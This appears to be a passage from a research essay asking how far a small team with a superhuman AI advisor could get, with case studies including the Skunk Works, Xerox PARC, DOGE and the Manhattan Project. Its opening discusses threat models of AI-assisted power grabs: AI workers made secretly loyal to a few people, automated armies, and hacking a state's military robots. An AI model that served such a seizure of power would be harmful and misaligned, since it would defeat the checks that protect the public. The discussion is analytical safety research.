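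But hired AI workers come with the seller's rules. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that they keep records of how people use them. If developers do this well, an AI worker could refuse an order much as a soldier or an official can today, and some of today's check on power would survive. AI is not loyal to one leader by default, and the danger comes mainly from people with enough authority to demand that loyalty, such as the head of an AI company or of a government. An ordinary customer who hires AI workers would not get it.

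Physical work is much harder to hire. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make enough of them. At that price, robots would be cheaper than almost any human worker, but matching people at all tasks would first take a lot of technical progress. People would also have to build the first robot factories, or at least the machines for them, so a holder who wants to replace human workers with robots would first have to employ a lot of human labour.

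Davidson told AXRP that he expects an automated army to use hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and military security staff looking for flaws. Making all these systems secretly obey a few people might be too hard, even for very capable AI.

Hacking might avoid the need to build anything. Forethought warns that someone with far better AI for cyberattacks than everyone else could take over the robots and drones a state's army already uses. The attack program would be ready to use and would give its holder physical force. But this works only if the army has already replaced many of its soldiers with machines.

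## Whether the speed came from the people or from their sponsor

An advisor can help its holder find talented people but cannot exempt them from the usual rules. How much its advice is worth to a small team therefore depends on whether teams like Johnson's were fast because of their people or because of their sponsor.

The Skunk Works' own people gave the customer much of the credit. Nicolai thought the only hitch in Johnson's fourteen rules was that they do not work unless the customer agrees to use them too. The customer's programme manager needs as much authority as the contractor's, and should report to somebody senior enough to make decisions. On the F-117 stealth fighter, the Air Force officer in charge reported to a three-star general. His office was about the size of Lockheed's management team of 20 to 30 people.

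Johnson said he had few imitators because companies would not give one person so much authority. In a passage that Good Science Project quotes, he added that he could not have taken many of his risks without the authority Lockheed and the military gave him.

### The same people with different customers

Johnson and Rich also described projects in which Skunk Works people, or people they had trained, worked under much closer supervision. These projects are useful for comparison because the people stay roughly the same while the customer changes.

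| Project | Who did the work | Supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetStar, a small jet | Skunk Works under Johnson | Six visitors at the mock-up review | 55 engineers took eight months |
| JetStar for the Navy | Skunk Works under Johnson | 300 visitors at a similar review | 27 months |
| Cheyenne, an Army helicopter | Managers whom Johnson had trained | 145 Army staff by the end | The Army cancelled it |
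| Sea Shadow, a stealth ship | Six Skunk Works people inside another Lockheed division | 85 Lockheed administrators and 50 Navy overseers | One experimental ship |
| F-117 | Skunk Works under Rich, after Johnson retired | A small Air Force office | Entered service |

Johnson let Jack Real, the manager of the Cheyenne helicopter program, and six of his supervisors follow the Skunk Works for six months. Within another six months, the Cheyenne program's purchasing department was larger than Johnson's entire engineering department, which was running seven projects. Ten Army test centres and bases had a say in the helicopter, and no single person spoke for the Army. On the Sea Shadow, a Navy commander demanded to know where the paint locker was, because every Navy ship had one.

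The table suggests that the customer mattered more than Johnson did. The F-117 succeeded without him in charge, and the Cheyenne failed although he had trained its managers. However, the evidence comes from two men who had good reason to blame their customers. Rich admitted that the Navy's JetStar was a little more complicated than the original. The Cheyenne also had a dangerous rotor problem, and a prototype crashed in 1969, killing the pilot. Better engineering advice might have fixed the rotor, but less paperwork would not have.

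The people are also hard to separate from the sponsor, because Johnson's record won him his sponsors. In 1938, the British Air Ministry hesitated to place a huge order on the word of a 28-year-old designer, and a senior Lockheed man had to vouch for him. When Johnson later proposed the U-2, officials asked why they should believe his price and his eight-month schedule, and a general answered that he had already proved it three times. The holder of an advisor might earn trust in the same way, with a series of accurate forecasts or working prototypes. But a record takes time to build, and a holder in a hurry may not have enough.

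### The teams that nobody remembers

People write books about the U-2 but rarely about a small team that spent three years on a machine that did not work, so the published cases are a biased sample. Suppose that companies set up 100 skunkworks, 90 of them with a powerful sponsor, and that 10% succeed with or without one. Nine of the ten successes will have had a powerful sponsor, and someone who studies only those ten will conclude that sponsors made the difference, even though 81 of the 90 failures had one too. The same mistake is possible with talent, small size or any of Johnson's rules.

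In *Organizing for Innovation*, Polsinelli (2020), an Air Force officer, studied how the American military adopts new technology. She chose the Skunk Works and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as her cases because both were widely acknowledged successes. She concluded from the Skunk Works that an innovative unit needs freedom from top management, motivated people with a senior champion, specific goals and a plan for getting the technology to its user. This advice is sensible, but she studied only successes, so her cases can't show how many failed units had the same things.

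She also reports that the management scholar Michael Tushman and colleagues compared four ways of organising innovation in thirteen businesses. A physically separate unit with close ties to senior managers worked best. Their study compares different designs, so it is better evidence than a list of successes, though thirteen businesses is a very small sample.

One of the Skunk Works' failures was a spy plane that Johnson agreed to build for the Air Force in 1956. It would burn liquid hydrogen and cruise above 100,000 feet at twice the speed of sound. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a plant to make the fuel would have used a tenth of Los Angeles's natural gas supply. Polsinelli reports that the aircraft could not reach the range the Air Force wanted, and that Lockheed spent $6 million and returned $90 million. Johnson had his usual methods and a willing customer, but the aircraft was still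 a bad idea. More authority would not have helped him, whereas an advisor could have worked out the range before Lockheed spent the $6 million.

### Counting every team

One way around the selection problem is to count ordinary teams as well as famous ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans did this in a paper in *Nature* in 2019, which covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether small teams produce more disruptive work, meaning work that later authors cite without also citing the earlier work it was built on. Their measure for a paper is

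D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

As team size increased from one person to 50, the average ranking for disruption fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Most of the difference remained when Wu and his colleagues compared the same people's work on smaller and larger teams. This suggests that small teams do not score higher just because they attract better people.

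The measure has since drawn a lot of criticism. Longer reference lists give later papers more chances to cite something on the list, which raises k. If k in the example rises from 20 to 120, D falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the paper is just as original. Reference lists and research teams have both grown over the decades, so large teams can look less disruptive partly because their papers are more recent. In 2025, Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli re-examined the effect of team size with this in mind and found it remarkably small. From about eight authors upwards, larger teams scored higher.

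The statistical case for small teams is much weaker than it looked in 2019, and it was about originality, not speed. Wu and his colleagues found that large teams tend to develop existing ideas. The holder of an advisor needs that kind of work because they already have the idea.

### Why a firm might hide its inventors

*Leveraging resistance to change and the skunk works model of innovation* (Fosfuri and Rønde, 2009) presents a formal economic model of why a firm would separate its inventors from everyone else. In the model, researchers try to invent a new technology while a production department runs the old one. If management adopts the invention, the researchers gain a reward B, such as money, status or satisfaction, and the production workers bear a cost F, because they have to retrain and give up routines that worked. The production workers therefore try to improve the old technology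 enough for management to keep it.

This resistance can be good for the firm. In the 1950s, the chemical company DuPont considered switching from nylon to polyester for car tyres. Its nylon engineers improved their own product so much that management shelved the polyester. In the model, both sides work hardest when they are evenly matched.

But researchers can avoid the fight by choosing a project that threatens nobody. Let p be the chance that a project works, and γ the value that a unit of research effort creates compared with a unit of the production department's effort. When the researchers are the stronger side, their expected gain, after the effort they spend on the contest, is

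p(B − F/γ)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Modest project | Radical project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works (p) | 100% | 50% |
| Reward to the researchers (B) | 10 | 30 |
| Cost to the production department (F) | 8 | 34 |
| Value of research effort (γ) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Researchers' expected gain if production can see their choice | 2 | 0.8 |

Researchers who work in the open choose the modest project, although the radical one would earn the firm more. If management hides them, the production department can't see which project they have chosen, and it expects a radical one and resists accordingly. Choosing the modest project would no longer reduce that resistance, so the researchers choose the radical one, because its average reward is 15 instead of 10.

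Fosfuri and Rønde predict that a skunkworks will be most useful in large, established firms, where change is hardest on production workers. They also predict that it will stop working if the accounts or a stray memo reveal what the researchers are doing. A cash bonus for an adopted invention isn't enough to motivate radical work, since a modest project would earn the same bonus with less risk, so the researchers have to like radical work for its own sake.

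On this theory, the firm needs both the right people and a manager with the power to isolate them. A superhuman advisor would raise p and γ, and a production department facing much stronger researchers would put less effort into resisting them. That is encouraging for the holder, but the model assumes that management will adopt whichever technology is worth more.

### Xerox PARC

The copier company Xerox is the usual example of a management that did not. In 1970 it opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, a continent away from its headquarters, and gave some of the best computer scientists in the country a lot of freedom. By 1973 they had the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display, and were developing Ethernet to connect such machines. (Digitopoly's *What does a Skunk Works do?* credits PARC with the mouse as well, but that came from Engelbart's team,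 some of whom moved to PARC.)

Xerox built about 2,000 Altos and never put the machine on general sale. Its commercial successor, the Star, cost more than $16,000 when it came out in 1981, the same year as the far cheaper IBM PC. Apple's engineers visited Xerox PARC in 1979, and in 1984 the company released the Macintosh, which made the same style of computing popular.

Xerox did profit from one of PARC's inventions, the laser printer. Gary Starkweather had begun work on it at another Xerox laboratory, where his superiors discouraged him, and he moved to PARC to continue. Xerox launched a large laser printer in 1977 and earned billions of dollars from the technology. This fits Fosfuri and Rønde's theory rather well. A laser printer resembles a copier, so Xerox's factories, salespeople and repairers could handle it without much change. The personal computer would have required most of them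 to learn a new business.

PARC had talent, money and freedom, and it gave Xerox, its parent company, an unusually good picture of the future of office work. That put Xerox in much the same position as a large organisation that owns a superhuman advisor. Better answers from PARC would hardly have helped unless they included a way to persuade Xerox's headquarters.

A successful team can also make it harder for the parent to use its work. Oliver and Cole (2019), in *The interplay of product and process in skunkworks identity work*, followed a skunkworks at a consumer products company for 35 months. The team thought of itself as fast, flat and open, unlike its parent. This self-image motivated its members, but such a team can grow so distant from the parent that its members have trouble going back. According to Digitopoly, fitting a skunkworks' results into normal operations usually takes as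 much effort as the skunkworks itself.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had much more powerful support than PARC. President Trump created it by executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, to cut spending and staff. Elon Musk led it in practice, although the White House told a court that he had no formal authority over it. In March 2025 Musk said it had just over 100 people and planned to grow to 200. The federal government had more than two million civilian employees.

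Trump's orders gave DOGE access to agencies' unclassified records and computer systems. Each agency had to set up a DOGE team and consult it about which contracts, grants and buildings to give up. A team could object to filling a vacancy, but the agency's head could overrule it.

DOGE was fast. By April 2025, it had already reported 65% of the contracts and 92% of the grants it would eventually list as terminated, according to *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Close to 140,000 employees accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* reports that, by the White House budget office's count, more than 260,000 employees left the government in 2025. That figure includes early retirements and the effects of a hiring freeze.

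The savings are much less certain. Musk had once talked of $2 trillion, and DOGE eventually claimed $215 billion, about 3% of a year's federal spending. Of this, $110 billion was for contracts, grants and leases. GAO checked the $61 billion that DOGE claimed for contracts against federal records:

| What the records showed | Share of DOGE's claim for contracts |
|---|---|
| The agency had ended the contract, at least in part | $26.4 billion |
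| The agency had not ended the contract | $27.4 billion |
| GAO could not identify the contract | $7.2 billion |

GAO warns that the middle figure may be slightly too high, because nobody updated the records of several thousand contracts at the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Ending a contract also doesn't always save its full value. GAO looked closely at 21 contracts and found that agencies had released $77.8 million, while DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion for just two of them. In August 2025, Politico checked $32.7 billion of claimed contract savings and put the real figure at about $1.4 billion.

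One of GAO's two large cases was DOGE's claim to have saved $1.7 billion on computer support at more than 700 military medical sites. DOGE had picked the contract for termination but agreed to keep it after officials explained its purpose. The claim stayed on DOGE's website. In another case, the Air Force cut over $28 million from a contract to modernise financial systems, then gave the same firm a new $27.4 million contract to finish the work.

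DOGE's defenders point to more than the totals. The Washington Times (2026) conceded that DOGE had come nowhere near its target, but credited it with finding billions of dollars of waste, shrinking a bloated workforce and inspiring similar efforts around the country. Russ Vought, Trump's budget director, told Congress that DOGE had made "some really important strides" (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*). Musk called it "a little bit successful" but said he would not do it again.

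House Oversight Democrats called DOGE a catastrophe that weakened public services and endangered people's privacy. Elizabeth Linos, a professor of public management at Harvard, told Bogardus and Waldman that agencies had lost expertise and that waiting times were rising. Some agencies have had to recruit again. The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026) reports that the government advertised more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, up from about 68,000 in the last five months of 2025.

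A president's backing does not exempt a team from the law, as the officials behind the Iran-Contra affair found in the 1980s. DOGE was soon in court. In March 2025, Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, ruled that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution when they shut down USAID. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Another judge barred DOGE from Social Security's personal records, but the Supreme Court lifted that ban in June while the case continued. In July the Supreme Court also let the administration go ahead with plans for mass layoffs that a judge in California had blocked. These higher-court decisions were mostly temporary and did not settle whether DOGE had acted legally, but they let it continue its work. By July USAID no longer existed as a separate agency.

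Musk left in May 2025, after clashing with other officials. In November, the head of the government's personnel office said of DOGE, "That doesn't exist", according to The Japan Times (2025). Its formal mandate ran out on 4 July 2026, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) found its people still embedded in the government.

DOGE is good evidence that a sponsor can make a small team fast even when the team does not know the organisation well, but it is also a warning about speed without good advice. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used AI to flag wasteful contracts. ProPublica found that the program read only the beginning of each contract and sometimes gave a value of $34 million for contracts worth about $35,000. A superhuman advisor would have chosen far better targets,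 and could have told DOGE which work the government would have to buy again if it cancelled the contracts.

### Whether such a team can build

Cutting takes much less cooperation than building. The government can end a contract on its own authority by sending written notice, though it may owe the contractor a settlement. To replace a computer system, it needs people who understand the old one, permission to connect the new one, and staff willing to use it.

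Even DOGE, the president's own team, could lack the authority to install a program. Lavingia wanted to build software at Veterans Affairs, but in just over 50 days there he never got approval to put any of it into use, according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025). *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* quotes his complaint that security policies stopped him from installing Git and Python, which are basic programming tools. He thought it would take an act of Congress to make it easier for employees to get things done. He also wrote that agency heads made the real decisions and let DOGE take the blame. That was not true everywhere, since Nextgov reports that DOGE staff led layoffs at several agencies before those agencies had political heads.

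DOGE's best-known attempt to build something was its push to move federal pension processing online. The personnel office did this work on paper in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led the push, and in 2025 the office stopped taking new applications on paper. However, the office had been testing an online application before DOGE existed. Gebbia and several other DOGE veterans have since moved to the National Design Studio, a small unit under the White House chief of staff that redesigns government websites.

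An earlier team did better when it repaired HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy insurance under President Obama's health law. The site opened on 1 October 2013 and failed so badly that only six people managed to enrol on the first day. It already had a powerful sponsor, since the law was Obama's most important domestic achievement. Later that month, the White House brought in a handful of experienced engineers, including Mikey Dickerson from Google. They identified the failing parts and held short meetings twice a day, in which the people who knew most about a problem did the talking. By early December the site worked for most users, and by the end of the enrolment period about 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through it. Obama then set up a permanent team of this kind, the US Digital Service, which Trump later turned into DOGE.

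HealthCare.gov is almost the reverse of the Cheyenne, because the sponsor stayed the same and new people made the difference, though the White House also paid the site much closer attention after it failed. A superhuman advisor could probably have found the faults sooner than Dickerson did. But the new engineers also needed the White House to let them in and to make the contractors, who still did most of the repairs, act on the engineers' findings.

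## How many people production and upkeep require

As with the repair of HealthCare.gov, a few people in an aircraft project work out what to do and many more do it. Nicolai gives the largest number of people that the Skunk Works itself employed in each phase of its stealth programme, which began with a demonstrator called Have Blue and led to the F-117:

| Phase | Peak direct staff |
|---|---|
| Have Blue demonstrator | 340 |
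| Full-scale development of the F-117 | 2,500 |
| Production | 4,000 |
| Support for aircraft in service | 1,200 |

At the peak, there were roughly 160 employees for each of the 20 to 30 managers. Even Have Blue, a program of two small aircraft, employed four times as many people as the 81 who worked on the U-2.

Nicolai doesn't count subcontractors. By his figures, the airframe makes up about half the purchase price of a typical fighter, electronics 25%, engines 20% and everything else 5%. If other firms' staff were proportional to their share of the price, F-117 production took roughly 8,000 people. The real number may be lower, because Lockheed saved effort by adapting engines and flight-control computers from other fighters. The estimate excludes the Air Force's own pilots and mechanics.

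These thousands of people built only 59 production aircraft over about eight years. The Skunk Works normally builds in small quantities, as Nicolai acknowledged, and it still does. In September 2026 it was planning four more Vectis drones, with a first flight due in 2027 (D'Urso, 2026, *Lockheed Martin Expands Vectis Production With Four Additional Aircraft*). Lockheed mass-produces aircraft elsewhere. Its main factories built the 1,700 or so jets that followed the XP-80, and the company expected to deliver 170 to 190 F-35 fighters in 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lockheed CEO Pitches F-35 Upgrade as ‘Bridge’ to F-47*).

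### The learning curve

Building more aircraft takes more labour, but not in proportion, because workers get quicker and engineers find easier ways to do each job. The American engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in 1936. On an 80% learning curve, every doubling of the number built cuts the labour on the latest aircraft by 20%. If the first aircraft takes an amount of labour L, then aircraft number n takes

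L × n^(−0.322)

The exponent is the logarithm of 0.8 to base 2. The second aircraft takes 0.8L, the fourth 0.64L and the eighth 0.512L. Adding up the whole run gives these totals:

| Aircraft built | Labour on the last one | Average per aircraft | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of L | 100% of L | 1 × L |
| 10 | 48% | 63% | 6.3 × L |
| 59 | 27% | 38% | 22.6 × L |
| 6,000 | 6% | 9% | 537 × L |

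Building 59 aircraft, the number of production F-117s, takes about 23 times the labour of building the first one. Building a wartime quantity of 6,000 takes about 540 times the labour of the first, even though the last aircraft needs very little labour.

The number of workers also depends on the deadline. Suppose the first aircraft takes 100 worker-years (an invented figure). Then 59 aircraft take 2,260 worker-years, which is about 280 people for eight years or 1,130 people for two. Building 6,000 aircraft takes about 6,700 people for eight years or almost 27,000 for two. Someone trying to stay ahead of rivals will probably want the aircraft in two years, and so needs four times as many workers as on the eight-year schedule.

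Nicolai thought most of the industry would assume an 80% curve for aluminium and an 88% curve for composites, such as carbon fibre set in resin. On an 88% curve, 59 aircraft take about 34 times as much labour as the first, and 6,000 take nearly 1,500 times as much. He therefore wanted designers to use composites only for a compelling reason, such as saving weight. An advisor should be good at making that kind of choice.

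The advisor could also tell factory workers some of what they would otherwise learn by practice. If the advice is worth the experience of building 99 aircraft, the first aircraft takes only as much labour as the hundredth otherwise would. The labour for 59 aircraft then falls from 22.6L to 12.4L, a saving of 45%. For 6,000 aircraft the saving is only 5%, because workers who build thousands soon learn the same things anyway.

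On long runs, a simpler design helps much more. Nicolai recommended few parts, few drilled holes, and parts that position themselves during assembly. If the advisor finds a design that halves the labour on the first aircraft, and the learning curve stays the same, total labour halves however many aircraft the factory builds. But 6,000 aircraft would still take almost 270 times as much labour as the first aircraft of the old design.

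### Keeping a fleet flying

Once the factory has finished, the aircraft still need crews, mechanics, spare parts and fuel. Nicolai divides the cost of a military aircraft programme over ten years roughly as follows:

| | Fighter | Bomber or transport |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 5% | 5% |
| Buying the aircraft | 40% | 30% |
| Operation and support | 55% | 65% |

People account for more than half of a fighter's operation and support costs, and therefore for over a quarter of its total ten-year cost. Research and development, where an advisor does most of its work, accounts for 5% of the total, so the advisor would save no more than that by doing all of it for free.

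Its designs could save far more than that. Nicolai wanted equipment at chest height and only one layer deep, so that a mechanic never has to remove one box to reach another. He also suggested that pilots do most of their peacetime training in simulators while the aircraft stay in storage, ready to fly. If such measures halved the cost of operation and support, they would save 27.5% of a fighter's total cost, more than five times as much as free research. But the Air Force would have to accept the new way of training, and it would still have to pay the other half of the operation and support costs.

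Small fleets also wear out. The CIA acquired 24 U-2s, including four that the Skunk Works built from spare parts and usable sections of crashed aircraft. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that only six could fly by the summer of 1966. Equipment added over ten years had made the aircraft so heavy that it had lost almost half its range. The CIA and the Defense Department had to order 12 of a larger version, which Lockheed finished delivering in December 1968. So even the U-2 needed a second round of design and production within 12 years of its first flight over the Soviet Union.

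### Designing and producing the atomic bomb

In May 1964, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. It paid three young physicists who had new doctorates and no experience with weapons. They could use only unclassified information and basic technical help. The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's own weapons experts apparently judged the design credible. (The public version of the report is heavily redacted.)

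The Manhattan Project did both design and production:

| | Nth Country Experiment | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | About 125,000 at the peak |
| Time | Just under three years | About three years, to August 1945 |
| Cost | A few salaries and some technical support | About $1.9 billion |
| Result | A design on paper | Three bombs, including the one for the test |

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about $74 million, or 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The two main production sites, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, received more than 80%.

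The three physicists had an easier task than Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody at Los Alamos could be sure of, and they had 20 more years of published science. They also never had to build or test anything. But a superhuman advisor would give its holder at least as good a start, so the comparison is still a fair guide to what advice can save. Without Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project would still have cost over $1.8 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

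The 4% understates the value of knowing the answer in advance. The Manhattan Project built some of its plants as insurance because nobody knew which would succeed, and an advisor that knew could have saved part of their cost. Design and construction overlapped, so an earlier design would have ended the project sooner only if the plants had also been ready earlier.

### The A-12

The A-12 project began with an even smaller team than the U-2's. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the Skunk Works group had only 50 people in the spring of 1959, when it started on a full-scale mock-up. By 1965, according to McIninch, 1,835 people were at the secret test site in Nevada and contractors were working three shifts a day. The fleet had about 11 aircraft, so the site had around 170 people per aircraft, not counting workers at the factory in Burbank.

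Those people had built much of what a small airport needs, including a runway that took more than 25,000 cubic yards of concrete and tanks for 1.3 million gallons of fuel. Because the A-12 burned a special fuel, the project's plans also included separate fuel depots in California, Alaska, Greenland, Okinawa and Turkey.

Almost every date slipped:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Delivery of the first aircraft, as promised | End of May 1961 |
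| First flight | 26 April 1962 |
| First flight with both of the intended engines | 15 January 1963 |
| First flight at three times the speed of sound | 20 July 1963 |
| The CIA declares the aircraft ready for use | November 1965 |
| First mission | 31 May 1967 |
| Last mission | 8 May 1968 |

Costs rose as well. Lockheed quoted $96.6 million for 12 aircraft, about $8 million each. By October 1961 the cost had reached $136 million and was still climbing, so the CIA cut the order to ten, for $161.2 million, about $16 million each. The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, had even larger overruns, which might have stopped the project if the Navy had not transferred $38 million left over at the end of its financial year. In November 1963, the CIA's director told President Johnson that the government had spent $400 million and would need another $300 million to produce 15 aircraft.

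Kelly Johnson had used the same methods to deliver the U-2 to the same customer under budget. The main difference was probably how much of the A-12 was new. After a late change to the design, he wrote in the project log that the project was 12 times as hard as anything his team had done. Fuel, lubricants and hydraulic fluid for the A-12's speed did not exist yet. A camera window that stayed clear in the heat took three years and $2 million. The air intakes were still giving trouble in 1965, after more than 10,000 wind-tunnel tests.

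A superhuman advisor could have helped with all of these, and might well have saved the programme a year or two. It would have been less useful against careless work. Workers in Burbank left nuts, bolts and metal shavings inside the engine housings, and the engines sucked them in. By July 1963, mechanics had removed engines 18 times because of such damage. Workers at the factory began lifting each housing, rocking it and listening for anything loose.

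In December 1965 an A-12 crashed just after take-off because an electrician had connected two gyroscopes the wrong way round. The pilot ejected safely. The manufacturer had warned that somebody might make this mistake, but the warning didn't prevent the crash because no one acted on it, not even by painting the connectors different colours.

Johnson had already seen that the project needed more supervision. In August 1965 he decided to move to the test site full time, and he increased supervision of the electrical group by 500%. He also tightened inspections and, as he put it, "made inspection stick". His fourteen rules had worked partly by removing inspectors and managers, but this aircraft was so complicated, and had so many people working on it, that he had to put some of them back.

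### Lockheed's loss in 2025

The Skunk Works has recently had far more expensive trouble. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported a pre-tax loss of $950 million on a classified aeronautics programme in the second quarter of 2025, without naming the unit responsible. Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Flags $1.6 Billion in Charges as New CFO Digs Deep* (2025) reported that the company had said the losses involved the Skunk Works, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes the programme as a Skunk Works project.

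Lockheed had already recorded a $555 million loss on the same programme at the end of 2024. The magazine puts the total above $2.1 billion, but a later quarterly filing, Lockheed Martin (2026), gives a safer figure of about $1.8 billion up to 28 June 2026 and says more losses are possible. The causes it lists for the $950 million include worsening performance in software development, problems getting the parts to work together, a new test plan and design changes for safety.

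Another problem was that the contract set fixed prices for the first phase and for options on later ones, which makes the contractor bear the extra cost if development is more expensive than expected. Nicolai had advised in 1997 that a development contract should never have a fixed price. By his account, every such contract that the United States awarded in the early 1980s had either ended early or lost the contractor money.

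Because the programme is secret, outsiders can't tell how many people work on it or how much of the loss comes from production. An advisor might also do very well at software and integration. So the loss is weak evidence that the programme needed more people, but it does show what the Skunk Works gets from its parent company. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses* (2025) reports that Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, assigned experts from across the company to the programme. Lockheed still made a net profit of $342 million that quarter, down from $1.6 billion a year earlier. The same loss would almost certainly have bankrupted an independent team the size of the U-2's.

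### Goals that need one copy

Defenders of small teams can reply that some goals never require mass production. The A-12, despite its delays, met one such goal in 1967, when the American government wanted to know whether North Vietnam had surface-to-surface missiles. A-12s based on Okinawa flew seven missions between 31 May and 15 August, and by mid-July their photographs had established with a high degree of confidence that there were none. A hundred more aircraft would hardly have improved the answer. The missions did need tankers to refuel the A-12s in the air and Eastman Kodak's plant in New York State to develop the first films, but the tankers and the plant already existed.

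A demonstration may also need only one or two copies. Have Blue had to show that an aircraft could be very hard to see on radar, and two aircraft were enough. A team that only wants to win a sponsor or prove to rivals that something is possible can stop after the demonstration. The F-117 needed 4,000 production workers because the Air Force wanted to use it in war.

Software needs even fewer people, because copying a finished program takes almost no work. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014, WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users, or more than eight million users per employee. No aircraft maker could come near that ratio. Other companies had made the phones and built the networks, and WhatsApp's own staff still had to run servers and fix bugs. But programmers need to correct a program only once, whereas mechanics have to repair every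 aircraft separately.

Proofs, designs and recipes are equally easy to copy, but they don't always achieve the goal by themselves. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. The trials then took most of the year, and vaccinating a country took hundreds of millions of doses.

Some products reproduce themselves. If a kilogram of a new wheat variety yields 30 kilograms of seed, and farmers replant all of it, five seasons produce about 24,000 tonnes. The farmers do nearly all the work, but they would have been growing wheat anyway. A small team with an advisor could change what a country eats without employing many people, although it would have to wait for the harvests and persuade farmers to try the seed.

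| Goal | Copies needed | Work left after the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a factual question | A few machines at most | Operating them until the answer is clear |
| Prove that something is possible | One or two | Very little |
| Publish a proof or release a program | One, which others can copy | Checking, corrections and perhaps servers |
| Introduce a new crop | A little seed | Farmers' ordinary work |
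| Vaccinate a country | Hundreds of millions of doses | Production, delivery and injections |
| Equip an air force | Dozens to thousands of aircraft | Production, training and maintenance |
| Occupy or govern a country | Not a matter of copies | Soldiers, police and officials for as long as it lasts |

A goal that requires making only one of something can still take many people. A country may want only one large dam, but building it takes thousands of workers. The Manhattan Project had 125,000 workers and made just three bombs by August 1945. A small team can achieve such a goal only if the first copy is easy to make or if the team can buy the difficult parts from someone who already makes them.

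Most plans for a decisive strategic advantage seem to belong near the bottom of the table, because they usually require forces in many places for a long time. The most likely exceptions are plans that rely on intelligence or software, since a government that can read its rivals' messages or disable their weapons may not need many weapons of its own.

But rivals can respond to such an advantage, sometimes quickly. Before the U-2 entered service in 1956, CIA officials expected it to fly safely over the Soviet Union for 18 months to two years. Soviet radar tracked it from the beginning, and by August Richard Bissell doubted that it would last six months. The overflights continued for almost four years, until the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960. By then the CIA had already ordered the A-12 to replace it.

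## How much can be bought before prices, sellers and governments react

A small team has to buy whatever it can't make, and that takes money. The holder of a superhuman advisor can try to raise money by asking which prices are about to rise and buying before they do. But market impact, the effect of the holder's own trades on prices, limits what even a perfect forecast can earn.

### The square-root law

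There is a good rule for how much an order moves the price. Let Q be the value of the whole order, V the value of everything the market trades in a day, and s the daily volatility, which is the size of a typical day's price movement. The order moves the price by about

s × √(Q/V)

When volatility is 2%, an order worth 1% of a day's trading raises the price by about 0.2%, and an order four times as large raises it by 0.4%.

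The most thorough test of the square-root law uses almost eight years of records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Big traders split a large order into many small ones, and outsiders usually can't tell which of them belong together, but these records link orders to trading accounts. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) measured the exponent, which should be 0.5 for a square root, in 2,299 sets of data on individual stocks and found an average of 0.489. Simulated prices that followed an exact square root also gave 0.489, so the small gap probably comes from the method. The average across the 1,293 most active traders was 0.493. They also found that the formula needs multiplying by about 0.84 on average, so the simple version slightly overstates the cost.

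Studies of other markets find similar results. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) reports that price movement grows with the square root of order size in futures on the Eurostoxx share index, for orders differing in size by a factor of up to 10,000. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found an exponent of 0.50, also a square root, for Apple shares between December 2024 and August 2025. He studied only that stock, and the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66, but even this range rules out price movement proportional to order size.

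Two papers suggest that a trader cannot avoid the cost by hiding or by buying slowly. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, concludes that the effect is mechanical and should appear even when nobody can tell who is buying. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write that a trader who buys ten times more slowly pays essentially the same.

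The cause of the law is still disputed, which matters to someone who would trade only occasionally. Bonart thinks the market learns the habits of regular traders and adjusts prices to them. On one reading of his theory, an isolated order would not follow the law, and in a simple model of such a market, the buyer could save money by buying slowly. Bouchaud and his colleagues, who examine the theory, work at a hedge fund whose own isolated orders don't seem to fit this reading, though they want to check the data again.

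### What a good forecast earns

Suppose that the advisor expects a share to rise by 1%. Its daily volatility is 2%, and $1 billion of it changes hands each day. The price follows a square root during the buying too, so the first shares cost almost nothing extra and the last ones cost the full price movement. On average the trader pays two thirds of the final movement, because the average height of √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3. If e is the trader's edge, here 1%, the profit is

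Q × (e − ⅔ × s × √(Q/V))

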